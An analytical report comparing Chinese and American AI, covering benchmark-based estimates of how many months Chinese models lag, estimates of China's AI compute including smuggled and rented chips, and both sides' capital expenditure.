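| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
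|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (private) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
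| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |

CAISI converts these results into one ability score, on a scale where every 200 points roughly triple a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro means its odds are about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

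Nearly all of that gap comes from three benchmarks on which V4 Pro falls far behind: CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles; PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another language; and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles. On school competition mathematics, the models are so close to full marks that the tests can hardly separate them. CAISI had found a similar pattern in Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025. That model beat GPT-5 on one mathematics test, 93.1% to 91.8%, but solved only 40% of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, against GPT-5's 73.5% (CAISI, 2025).

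Critics objected to the private tests. Outsiders cannot check PortBench, which CAISI built and has not published. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) describes a popular thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that called the evaluation a "hit piece". It also reports that other developers posted results putting V4 Pro at the frontier on advanced academic problems. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one.

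CAISI has reasonable answers to some of these objections. It chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Private tests prevent developers from training on the questions. The widest gap in the table is on a public benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, although CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's score there from part of the test.

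The choice of domains is a more serious problem. CAISI gives each domain equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only one of the nine tests that covers abstract reasoning, so this one set of puzzles counts for a fifth of the result. CAISI's next evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), found in July that Zhipu's model of 16 June was level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a lag of six months. Some of the drop from eight months to six probably comes from the change of tests. The new assessment left out abstract reasoning, and GLM-5.2 was clearly better than V4 Pro only in cyber. The two models scored within three percentage points of each other on all seven tests of software, science and mathematics that they shared.

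CAISI also compared costs and found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across the seven. The comparison is narrow because CAISI excluded American models that cost significantly more per token or did significantly worse on public benchmarks, which left only GPT-5.4 mini, and then counted only tasks that both models solved. The result supports the claim that V4 Pro is good value among models of similar ability, but a company that now pays for GPT-5.5 can't use it to estimate how much it would save by switching or how much work V4 Pro would fail to do.

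### Hacking skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has measured the lag for cyber skills alone. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the institute had measured six to ten months. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.)

On the institute's 70 tests of narrow skills, GLM-5.2 came closest to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 4.3 months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to the same model. On the institute's tests, V4 Pro came between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. The gap was somewhat longer on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

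*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but remained well short of the frontier. In one of its two tests, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

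The other test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. On average, the most capable models achieved the strongest kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine, for 20 of the 41 flaws. K3 achieved it for none. The evaluators had switched off the safety filters around the American models, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the evaluators did.

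### Kimi K3 in its maker's tests and in others

Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks when it announced K3. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these three models had been out for 49 days, so the results suggest a lag of less than two months.

The choice of benchmarks explains part of this. Of the 35, 24 tested vision or agentic work, in which a model carries out tasks with software tools. None tested hacking, biology, very long texts or pure reasoning, and the few that included mathematics were not demanding. Scaling01 concludes that K3 is comparable to the best American models in coding, but that these benchmarks cannot support a claim about its general ability.

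Outside tests confirmed some of Moonshot's claims. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 was the first Chinese model to lead a ranking where people compare web pages built by different models, scoring 1,679 to Claude Fable 5's 1,631. K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes chips run efficiently. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated K3 at 1,668 on a test of office work, between Opus 4.8 at 1,600 and Fable 5 at 1,760.

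In mathematics, however, K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, while some models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved close to 90%. K3 also trailed GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, even though that model was seven months old.

K3 also used more tokens and time to get its results. In a test of long office assignments, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2.6, and took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5, partly because connections to Moonshot's own service were slow.

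Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that, before K3, American leaders took comfort in estimates that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. The article relied mostly on comparisons in which people vote for the answer they prefer, and K3 came very close to American models in the skills those votes reward. But K3's ECI score, which also reflects hard mathematics and science, implied a lag of about five months.

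### What private tests change

The three Chinese models that several groups tested in 2026 show how much the estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* identifies the earliest closed model with the same score on the Artificial Analysis index. Scaling01 did a similar calculation for K3. The table gives each model's lag in months at release.

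| Model | Developer's own tests | Artificial Analysis index at the time | Broader tests | Cyber skills only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | about 2 | 2.2 | 8 (CAISI) | up to 7 |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | 0.6 to 2, for coding | 3.4 | 6 (CAISI) | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 (July) | under 2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 (ECI, scaling01) | not given in months |

One explanation for the difference is contamination. If questions from a public test, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data, the model can score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. A developer can also raise the score without seeing the test's answers, by training the model on similar tasks. Epoch AI thinks developers of open models plausibly do more of this, because their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so it warns that its estimate of the lag may be too low.

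GLM-5.2 solved 75% of the public SWE-Bench Verified but only 42% of the private PortBench. That drop doesn't prove contamination, because the two tests involve different work and American models' scores also vary between them. Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, 87% to 81%, but lower on PortBench, 61% to 78%.

Artificial Analysis has since come to rely more on tests that developers cannot see, a practice that CAISI's critics disliked. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave these tests more weight "to prevent gaming" and dropped GPQA Diamond because the best models no longer differed much on it. Version 5 of the index went further in late October, and tests with private questions or hidden answers now account for 60% of the weight, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026).

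The largest coding test in version 5, FrontierCode 2.0, has 132 tasks from open-source projects. Each project's maintainers judge whether they would accept the model's change, and a single serious fault means a score of zero. Older tests mostly checked whether the code ran.

ITHome reports that the best open model was three points behind the leader on the old version of the index. On the new one, version 5, the gap was 12 points, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. (Moonshot had promised K3.1 Pro's weights but not yet released them. The best models with published weights, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32.) The models were the same, so the gap widened because the tests changed. Contamination is probably not the whole reason, because version 5 also gives more weight to long practical tasks, at which Chinese models may be worse.

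The gap between Chinese and American models varies by test. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any model, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. But on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37%, while the American model Opus 5.5 scored 68%.

By late November the gap had grown further, to 18 points, the difference between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. Most of the increase came from Anthropic's new model. Converting the gap into months would require knowing when an American model first reached K3.1 Pro's 47 points on the new tests. Artificial Analysis has created a second scale for such questions, the Progress Index, which covers the main language models since November 2022 and borrows from the ECI's method.

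On that scale, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The article appeared on 4 December, but Artificial Analysis had already tested K3.1 Pro by 28 October. If the 93 days are the gap between the two releases, the lag had grown to at least 130 days (over four months) by the time of the article. Other recent figures are higher, including one from an Epoch AI report, cited by Tom's Hardware, that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The nine months in the Tom's Hardware headline is an estimate of how far the lag could grow.

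### Gaps in percent

The American lead looks much smaller as a percentage. The best-known figure is 2.7%, from Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026*. It is based on the Arena ratings of March 2026. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503, so a model it led by 2.7% would be rated about 1,464.

That is a lead of 39 points, the same as in the Arena ratings of late November, so here too the leader wins about 56% of comparisons. The usual formula, for a lead of d points, is

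share of votes for the leader = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could subtract 1,000 from every rating and still predict the same votes. The ratings would then be 503 and 464, and the American lead would be 8.4%. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6%.

Even the 56% measures which answers voters prefer, not how well the models solve hard problems. When two models both answer an everyday question correctly, voters choose between them on style, however much the models differ in mathematical ability.

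The report of a 3% gap in October used a different index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial data company's research arm, which compared scores on the LiveBench benchmark. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Bloomberg Intelligence had put the gap at 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year.

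LiveBench does have a real zero, since a model can get everything wrong. But near the top of the scale, a small percentage difference in scores can be a larger percentage difference in mistakes. DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points out of 100 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost 14% more. The gap also depends heavily on the benchmark. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, an October update of the same DeepSeek model scored 45% below the leader.

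### Models held back before release

All these lags compare public releases. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview, its April 2026 model, only to selected partners. Scaling01 converted Anthropic's own figures into an ECI of about 161, well above the 155.5 that K3 scored three months later.

Counting Mythos Preview does not change K3's lag. The lag depends on when the frontier passed K3's level, which had happened by early March, and Mythos Preview came in April. A secret model changes the lag only if it was the first to pass the trailing model's level. Mythos Preview does raise the frontier, so K3's successors will need longer to reach it.

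Scaling01 suspects that K3 looked close to the frontier partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models. K3's later drop in the rankings fits this. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 fell from third on the Artificial Analysis index in July to ninth by mid-September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI.

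Chinese and American developers both finish models some time before releasing them, so the lag between their unreleased models is longer than the public lag only if American companies wait longer. Scaling01 thinks they do, because they test more thoroughly for safety, and says this could add about a month to the lag.

### The missing measurement

The most useful new figure would be an overall lag for the Chinese models released since July 2026, measured largely on private tests. The British and American institutes' assessment of K3 covers only hacking, and its estimate of K3's overall cyber ability rests on a single benchmark. Scaling01's ECI for K3 was preliminary. CAISI could give K3 its full set of tests without Moonshot's help, because it can run an open-weight model on its own machines, as it did with V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It would have to test the same domains each time to show a trend.

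It would also help to know the lag on long tasks. Scaling01 considers the gap important because the length of task a model can complete has been doubling about every four months, and a model that can do months of work would be a large strategic advantage. Most of the benchmarks behind the lags above use much shorter tasks. UK AISI's cyber ranges are an exception, and Chinese models were further behind on them than on short tests of the same skills.

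## How much computing power each side has

At the end of 2025, the AI chips inside China had the computing power of about two million H100s, roughly a tenth of the world's total. The United States had about seven times as much. Chinese companies also rented the equivalent of perhaps 700,000 to one million H100s in other countries. These figures are rough because smugglers hide their sales and cloud companies do not say how much they rent to Chinese customers.

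### Legal imports and Chinese-made chips

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, gives the most detailed count. Aqib Zakaria tried to add up every AI chip China has obtained, channel by channel. For the legal channels, he counted the chips of each type and converted them into H100-equivalents.

| Chips | Number | H100-equivalents |
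|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (before the October 2022 controls) | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD, two models | 36,000 | 22,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 600,000 | 202,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 650,000 | 499,000 |
| Nine other Chinese makers | 1,195,000 | 204,000 |

Legal imports come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 395,000 to 570,000. Zakaria trusts this figure most because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies whose filings reveal much about their sales to China. The figure leaves out orders for Nvidia's H200, which were still waiting for approval.

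Chinese-made chips add about 904,000 H100-equivalents, of which Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters. The range here is wider, 560,000 to 1.1 million, mainly because analysts disagree about how fast Huawei's chips are. Not all of these chips are made entirely in China. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found that the Ascend 910C contained processors manufactured by TSMC of Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

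China bought about 1.5 million H20s, more than all its other legally imported AI chips combined, but they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. This measure undervalues the H20 for running models, so China can probably serve more customers than its total in H100-equivalents suggests.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute at the median estimate and more than half at the upper end.

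Prosecutors and journalists have described chip-smuggling cases that add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 250,000 of these. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but most smuggling probably goes undetected.

Epoch AI dealt with this by estimating the same quantity in two ways. For the first estimate, it discounted the known cases for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled them up on the assumption that about 25% of the trade comes to light, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000. The combined figure of 660,000 is closer to the second estimate, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the first, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values and averaging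 them raises the median.

The 25% figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI took it partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible.

ChinaTalk's median is lower, at 452,000. The two estimates are closer in the number of chips, 378,000 against 466,000, but Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer, faster Blackwells. A single piece of news can change such estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when American prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

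Smuggled chips probably matter more to Chinese developers than their share of the total suggests, because smugglers have a strong incentive to bring in the best chips. However, Nvidia does not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies also use chips that never enter the country. ChinaTalk puts the total at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria added up the clusters that Chinese companies have built or rented abroad, mostly in South-East Asia, plus an allowance for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty is a project by ByteDance and the American cloud company Oracle in the Malaysian state of Johor.

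King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to nine million H100-equivalents. The lower bound is the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then what the leading American laboratories use, which left 11 million. She put the amount open to commercial customers at nine million.

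China could reach that upper bound only by renting every available chip in the world, so it is a poor guide to actual use. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000.

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the contract covers the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity in South-East Asia for five to seven years. These rentals were legal in May 2026, but the US government has since tightened its rules.

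Chinese laboratories seem able to use rented compute for large training runs, since Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their latest language models in South-East Asia. Zakaria doubts this, arguing that data takes too long to travel between China and a distant data centre. A reader replied that the delay hardly matters for training and that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

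### A check from the demand side

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* has a second part, in which Nick Corvino estimated China's compute from the work its chips do. He and Zakaria did not share their results until both had finished, and both arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, rented chips included. Corvino's calculation has four steps:

1. Chatbots, business software, recommendation systems and other services in China keep about 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock.
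2. Chips that serve users work only about 55% of the time, because demand falls at night and operators keep some in reserve. Running these services therefore takes about 431,000.
3. Chinese developers use about 298 million H100-equivalent hours a year for training. If each training chip works at 80% for four months a year, or 2,336 hours, this takes another 128,000. The total is now about 558,000.
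4. Only about 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment. The rest are in transit, being installed or idle. Dividing 558,000 by 0.2 gives 2.8 million.

The total depends heavily on the last step, the assumed share of chips in use. It falls to 1.9 million if 30% are in use and rises to 5.6 million if 10% are. Corvino acknowledges this and calls for more research.

He also appears to count some idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips that are idle at night or between training runs. If 20% is the share of chips working at a given moment, he should divide only the working chips by it. Adding the 237,000 from the first step to an average of 34,000 in training, then dividing by 20%, gives about 1.4 million. The match between the two ChinaTalk figures is therefore weak evidence that either is right, though it does suggest that China's compute is in the low millions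 of chips rather than a few hundred thousand or ten million.

### How the totals fit together

Published estimates of China's share of world compute range from 5% to about 14%. Most of the difference comes from what each one includes.

The lowest figure for China's share is in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which counts chips by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any of the largest American cloud companies. Google owned about 25%, or five million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure covers chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, but excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from China's smaller chipmakers.

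ChinaTalk's figures for the same three suppliers add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8% of the world's 20 million, so the two counts agree. Adding the smaller Chinese makers brings the total to about 1.4 million. Adding smuggled chips brings it to 1.8 million with ChinaTalk's estimate of smuggling, or two million with Epoch AI's.

In October 2026 Epoch AI published a different kind of count, based on customs records and Chinese production data, to work out where chips end up. The figures of 72% for the United States and about 10% for China come from this count. Customs data can reveal some chips that company accounts miss. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with smuggling.

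| Estimate | China's compute in H100-equivalents | Chinese-made chips | Smuggled chips | Rented abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by owner | just over 1 million | Huawei only | no | no |
| Epoch AI, by location | about 2 million (10% of 20 million) | yes | probably some | no |
| Epoch AI, smuggling report | about 2 million (660,000 is a third) | yes | yes | no |
| ChinaTalk, supply without rentals | 1.8 million | yes | yes | no |
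| ChinaTalk, supply with rentals | 2.8 million | yes | yes | yes |
| ChinaTalk, demand | 2.8 million (1.9 to 5.6 million) | yes | yes | yes |

All of them include legal imports, so two million is a reasonable figure for the number of chips inside China. The lowest row is below that mainly because it leaves out smuggled chips, and the highest is above it mainly because it adds rentals.

The agreement between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share sources. ChinaTalk took its numbers for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei from Epoch AI, and both groups built on the same earlier study of smuggling by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. If Epoch AI has misjudged Huawei's production, nearly every row in the table is wrong in the same direction.

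The United States had about 14 million H100-equivalents, 72% of 20 million. That is about seven times the two million inside China and about five times the nearly three million that Chinese companies can use, including rentals. Both ratios are lower than the ten to one in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, an earlier ChinaTalk article.

The figures for the end of 2025 are also going out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than the whole world had at the start of the year, and Huawei to produce 880,000. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped two million H100-equivalents of the TPU chips it builds for Google in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as all the chips inside China at the end of 2025. If the 10% in the customs count also covers shipments from 2026, China now has well over two million H100-equivalents, but the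 American total has grown by far more.

### From countries to laboratories

The gap between leading laboratories is larger than the gap between countries. It depends on how much compute each country has and on how much of it one laboratory can use:

ratio between laboratories = ratio between countries × (American laboratory's share of American compute ÷ Chinese laboratory's share of Chinese compute)

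OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. This is about 12% of the compute in the United States and close to the total for all of China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports a similar estimate, that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry.

No Chinese laboratory has published a comparable figure. If the top American laboratory has about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese one, the Chinese one has about 106,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the chips inside China. That seems plausible. As the AI Futures Project points out, chips in both countries are divided among many companies and uses that have nothing to do with the best language models. But American cloud companies rent large parts of their enormous stocks to OpenAI and Anthropic, while dozens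 of Chinese developers share a much smaller supply. Liang Wenfeng claims that DeepSeek has a twentieth of its American rivals' compute, which would be about 85,000 H100-equivalents if he meant a company the size of OpenAI.

The ratio probably varies a great deal between Chinese companies, because ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for large clusters abroad that start-ups usually can't afford. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents at home and 200,000 in Malaysia would trail OpenAI by less than six to one, so 16 to one is not a safe estimate for every Chinese company.

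### The largest sites

Individual data centres show a similar gap, and outsiders can check them using satellite images. Huawei's complex at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the roughly 1.1 million at Colossus 2, the SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that is currently the world's largest.

Epoch AI works this out from satellite images, company disclosures and what it knows about Huawei's chips. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling equipment in the images shows roughly how much power the chips can draw. To tell whether a building is in use, Epoch AI looks at the fans on the cooling towers. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so moving fan blades leave coloured traces in the picture.

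The first building at Horinger was running by June 2025, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second building had doubled the total by May 2026, and a third had doubled it again by August. Epoch AI expects 104,000 by the end of December and 141,000 in early 2028.

The difference matters most for training. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If each H100-equivalent sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, Colossus 2 could do that much computation in about 13 days, and Horinger would need about six months. Horinger would probably take longer than that because Huawei's software is less mature.

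Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, near Beijing, is larger than Horinger. It has had about 130,000 H100-equivalents since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, which is only 12% of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 123,000. It could reach 388,000 in late 2027. ByteDance may own and use this site, though Epoch AI calls this speculative.

South-East Asia has larger clusters. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre at Nusajaya in Johor had 280,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, with 490,000 planned for October. It does not name the data centre's users. If a Chinese company rents most of the site, that company's largest cluster is outside China and more than twice the size of any known cluster inside the country.

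China may also have large sites that nobody has identified. Federal Reserve staff who compared clusters in the two countries treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure (Federal Reserve, 2026; data to July 2025). An undiscovered site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be important news about one company but would raise the national total by only 5%.

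### Official totals in exaflops

Chinese officials publish their own figures, usually in exaflops (10¹⁸ operations a second). A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025.

This number can't be compared with the others until one knows what kind of operation it refers to. A chip does more operations per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 manages about 1,980 trillion a second with 8-bit numbers, about 990 trillion with 16-bit numbers and only about 67 trillion in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The same 1,590 exaflops would therefore be:

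- 0.8 million H100-equivalents if officials counted 8-bit operations
- 1.6 million if they counted 16-bit operations
- 24 million if they counted ordinary 32-bit operations, which is more than the world's entire stock and so cannot be right

The 16-bit reading is close to the two million from the independent counts. But chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high and applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Epoch AI uses the lower "dense" speed throughout. A national total that mixed the two would be too high.

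An official survey may also include older chips that no one would use for a language model today, and it may miss smuggled chips whose owners do not report them. The official figure can show roughly how fast China's capacity is growing if officials keep counting the same way, but it is a poor basis for comparing China with the United States.

### What electricity can make up for

China's clearest advantage is electricity, of which it generates about twice as much as the United States. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy, but the G7 countries and their partners dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing. An analyst quoted by TIME calls energy the AI input in which America is least competitive.

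Qian thinks the national total exaggerates the advantage. Industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and China has less electricity per person than the United States. The total also does not show how much power is available to data centres.

Plentiful power helps China use less efficient chips. Horinger needs about 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each, before cooling. Nvidia rates an H100 at 0.7 kilowatts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice the rating of its chips, so an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling included. Huawei also makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, which takes more power. One of its systems links 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's.

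The extra electricity is affordable. Running Horinger's chips for a year would cost about $150 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, while Epoch AI estimates the cost of building and equipping the site at $6.4 billion. Even if Chinese power cost half as much as American power, the yearly saving would be little more than 1% of the cost of the site. The main advantage of China's grid is that it can supply large new sites at all.

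But power can't replace missing chips. Matching the 14 million H100-equivalents in the United States at Horinger's efficiency would take about 30 gigawatts and 16 years of Huawei's chip production at its 2026 rate. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* finds that American data centres are much more cost-efficient than Chinese ones, despite China's cheaper electricity. It also finds that the race in raw performance would become extremely close if China could buy H200s freely. China's electricity would then matter much more, because it could power the new chips quickly.

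DeepSeek's plans show that chips are scarcer than power. It is building a data centre in Inner Mongolia that will eventually draw power on the scale of a gigawatt, and it intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips there, according to people cited by TechNode (2026). Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so 160,000 would match about 80,000 H100s. They would draw less than 300 megawatts, based on the figures Epoch AI uses for the same chip at Horinger. But 160,000 is about half of all the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how quickly Huawei can deliver them.

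## How much money each side spends and earns

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest $720 to $740 billion in 2026, five to seven times as much as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance probably will. The gap is larger in AI revenue, at about ten to one, and in venture funding. Adding these sums together would count some money twice. For example, OpenAI spends much of the money it raises from investors on renting computers, and the cloud company that owns them has already recorded their purchase as capital expenditure.

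### Capital expenditure

The American figures below come from Fitzgerald (2026), *Follow the CAPEX*, except for Microsoft's quarterly figures, which come from the Financial Times via Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Alibaba's quarterly figures are from 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026), and Tencent's are from The Standard's *Tencent Q3 adjusted profit down 5.7pc*. Baidu's figure and Alibaba's plan come from Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, which summarises a report by the rating agency Moody's. The ByteDance figure is from Bloomberg's *ByteDance Weighs Capex of as Much as $70 Billion in AI Push* (2026). Conversions use 6.70 yuan to the dollar, the rate in Alibaba's latest accounts.

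| Company | July to September 2026 | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion in 2026 |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion in 2026 |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion in 2026 |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion in 2026 |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan ($12.1 billion) | – |
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) | 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) over three years, announced in February 2025 |
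| Baidu | 11.4 billion yuan ($1.7 billion), April to June | – |
| ByteDance | no public accounts | up to $70 billion in 2026 (unnamed sources) |

The four American companies spent 84% more than a year earlier, and Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars between them in 2027. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also plans to spend $88 billion this year and $278 billion next year, according to Finance.ua. In China, Tencent spent more than six times as much as a year earlier, based on the increase reported in am730's *騰訊第三季純利升0.8% 資本開支按年擴大逾5倍*. Alibaba spent 60% more than a year earlier but a quarter less than in the previous three months.

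The Chinese total depends heavily on ByteDance, whose figures are the least reliable. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the company was discussing spending more than twice as much as it did in 2025. Less than three weeks earlier, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) had cited other unnamed sources reporting an increase of at least 25%.

The three listed Chinese companies invested about 330 billion yuan ($49 billion) from January to September, not counting Baidu's third quarter. This figure combines the first-quarter total in Lee's *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* with the companies' later reports. At their latest pace, they will invest about $72 billion for the year. With $70 billion from ByteDance, the four would spend $142 billion, close to the $140 billion that Moody's forecasts for China's leading technology companies.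 SemiAnalysis expects only about $100 billion from the same four, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, which would leave less than $30 billion for ByteDance. The four American companies will outspend them by about five to one if ByteDance spends $70 billion, and by about seven to one if SemiAnalysis is right.

Capital expenditure only approximates spending on AI. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in capital expenditure last quarter. Tencent's figure includes land, office campuses and intellectual property, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯：第三季度资本开支达814.33亿元* (2026).

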